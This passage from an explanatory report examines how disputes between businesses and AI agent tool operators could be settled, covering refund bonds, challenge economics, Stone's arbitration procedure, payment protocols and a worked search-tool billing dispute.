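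The marketplace also has to set aside part of the bond before each task starts. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a seller that has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit on possible refunds. If a hundred buyers receive $1,000 offers at once, each offer fits within the limit, but together they could bring the total to $190,000.

Automatic payment relies on someone checking for false claims. In Recourse, the person making a claim and the person challenging it each put up money, and the loser's money goes to the winner. If both put up the same amount, a challenge is worth making only when the challenger's confidence of being right exceeds:

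(1 + cost of checking / amount put up) / 2

The threshold is 50.5 percent when $100 is at stake and checking costs $1. It rises to 75 percent when $2 is at stake, and if checking also costs $2, no challenge can be profitable. Nobody would check the firm's $1.82 claims one by one, so the marketplace would have to combine them or check a sample itself.

### A procedure with deadlines

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a full procedure for disputes over transactions between agents. An agent can report a problem, but only its principal can file a dispute. Fixed software decides questions it can check from the records, such as whether a signature is genuine or an order exceeded a mandate. Arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough and what unclear terms meant.

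To dispute the $4,800 subscription, the firm would have to file within 14 days and pay a fee of $480, or 10 percent of the price, refundable if it won. The arbitrators would have 24 hours to decide, and the firm would get its money back if they missed the deadline. Either side could appeal within 48 hours for $720, and that decision would be final.

Such deadlines would have helped the cloud customers who waited months for Google, but they can also hurt a principal. Stone's sample terms release the payment if the buyer says nothing for 72 hours. That rule suits a delivered report better than a search tool whose results gradually get longer.

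Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, suggesting that about 40 percent of its cases are about unclear terms rather than whether something happened. If agent disputes follow the same pattern, many of them will remain unsettled even with better logs, and clear listings may prevent more disputes than detailed evidence can resolve.

The draft covers only disputes between American businesses, and it expired in October 2026. A newer draft, *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026), connects AP2's mandates to delivery checks, escrow, timeouts and a dispute procedure. It treats AP2 as a record of permission, not as an escrow service.

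### What a marketplace could use today

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | x402 payments, wallet spending rules, Commerce Payments Protocol escrow |
| Published, with sample software | AP2, Verifiable Intent |
| Prototype | Recourse bonds, Mandatelock |
| Proposal only | Agentic Settlement Protocol, RAILS, Stone's dispute procedure, listings with a maximum return length |

Mastercard has published the Verifiable Intent specification and sample code. The specification is still a draft (version 0.1), according to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)*.

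Payment systems are thus the furthest along, while systems for deciding whether a tool worked as promised barely exist. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, could speed up the work on records. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent permission. But Fortune notes that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting different companies' records.

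### The search tool dispute with complete records

Suppose the invented firm had found its search tool in a marketplace with all of these records. The tool's operator had promised in the listing that results would be at most 800 tokens, and the firm had signed a budget of $3 per task. The operator then released the update that lengthened each result to 4,000 tokens but did not change the listing.

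| Question | Record | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the firm authorise? | Signed budget | Up to $3 per task, so the $2.40 tasks stayed within it |
| Who operated the tool? | Identity check and signed results | The listed operator, unless someone stole its key |
| What did the operator promise? | The listing version recorded with each call | At most 800 tokens per result |
| What did the tool return? | Signed results | 4,000 tokens per result |
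| What did the agent spend afterwards? | Host's log and provider's receipts | $1.82 per task on text above the limit |
| Did the task need that spending? | Reruns with the earlier version | Partly a matter of judgement |

The listing sets the limit and the log shows how often the model read text beyond that limit, so the parties no longer have to argue about what a normal result is to settle the $1.82.

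The operator could still argue that the longer results saved the agent some searches. To test this, the marketplace could require operators to keep the previous version of a tool available for a month after each update. Running 20 tasks with each version would cost about $60 in model tokens, which is reasonable for an $18,240 claim but not for a single $1.82 one. Someone would also have to judge whether the answers were equally good.

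The operator also argues that the firm's host should have shortened old results. Nobody can determine from a log how much of the loss that excuses, but the marketplace could set a rule in advance. For example, the operator could pay for the excess text the first time the model reads it, and the principal could pay for every later reading. The operator would then owe for 19 readings of 3,200 tokens, or about 18 cents per task. Over 10,000 tasks that comes to $1,824, slightly less than the $1,900 the tool earns, so the marketplace could pay the claim from fees it had held back. The firm would still bear about $16,400, so it would have a strong reason to fix its host but would be poorly compensated for a promise someone else broke.

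The result changes if the operator publishes a new listing with a 4,000-token limit before the update. The operator has then broken no promise, and the dispute is about whether the firm had notice of the new limit. A host could avoid this dispute by refusing any version with a higher limit until the firm accepts the change.

If the tool had instead returned a false statement that led to the $4,800 subscription, the signed result would prove what the agent read. The mandate would show whether the order was within the firm's limit. A person would still have to decide whether the publisher had reason to know of the false statement.

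### What these records would cost

Complete logs contain the principal's questions and everything its agent read, some of it confidential. For purchases, Verifiable Intent limits this exposure by giving each company only the information it needs, including in a dispute, according to The Paypers. A tool marketplace could go further, because most of the search tool case doesn't depend on the text. The marketplace needs the listing version, the length of each result, the number of readings and the price. The firm could keep the text and give the marketplace only a hash of it, then reveal the text if the dispute was about whether the results were useful.

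Duties to delete data can conflict with the need for evidence. Aviv and colleagues list deletion requirements as a threat to accountability in AP2 because they can destroy evidence an arbitrator needs. If the firm has to delete a search result that contains personal data, the text can't be recovered from its hash. A fixed period for claims, followed by deletion, would give both sides a clear deadline, but a period short enough to protect privacy may end before the firm notices its loss.

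Payment delays matter less for cheap tools than for expensive ones. Holding the search tool's fees for three days would tie up about $190 of the operator's money, and the agent could keep working in the meantime. The same wait would be a much bigger problem for a seller of $4,800 subscriptions.

Delayed fees are easier on small operators than bonds, but they still burden newcomers most. The Agentic Settlement Protocol sets reserves and payment delays by risk, so a new seller would probably have more of its money held back, and for longer, than an established one. That protects buyers but favours companies that are already large. A free tool has no fees to hold back and may have nobody willing to post a bond. The marketplace could still list such tools with a clear label, and hosts could give them tighter limits on length and number of calls.

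The marketplace may also have a stake in the outcome. If it takes a 10 percent commission, it earns $190 a month from the firm's searches. If it has 100 similar customers, removing the tool would cost it $19,000 a month. If it also sells the model tokens, a refund might come out of its own revenue. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan want the decision to come from a neutral body that doesn't earn fees in the market it judges, but somebody has to pay for it. Stone's draft relies on arbitrators chosen by SwarmSync, Stone's own company. They are selected at random for each case and earn the same percentage whichever side wins, which gives them less reason to favour a regular customer.

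Automatic refunds would reduce favouritism. If every result above the declared length triggers a refund, the marketplace can't quietly exempt a popular tool. It can still write a rule that favours the operators who pay it most, so principals would need to see the rule, and any change to it, before they connect the tool.
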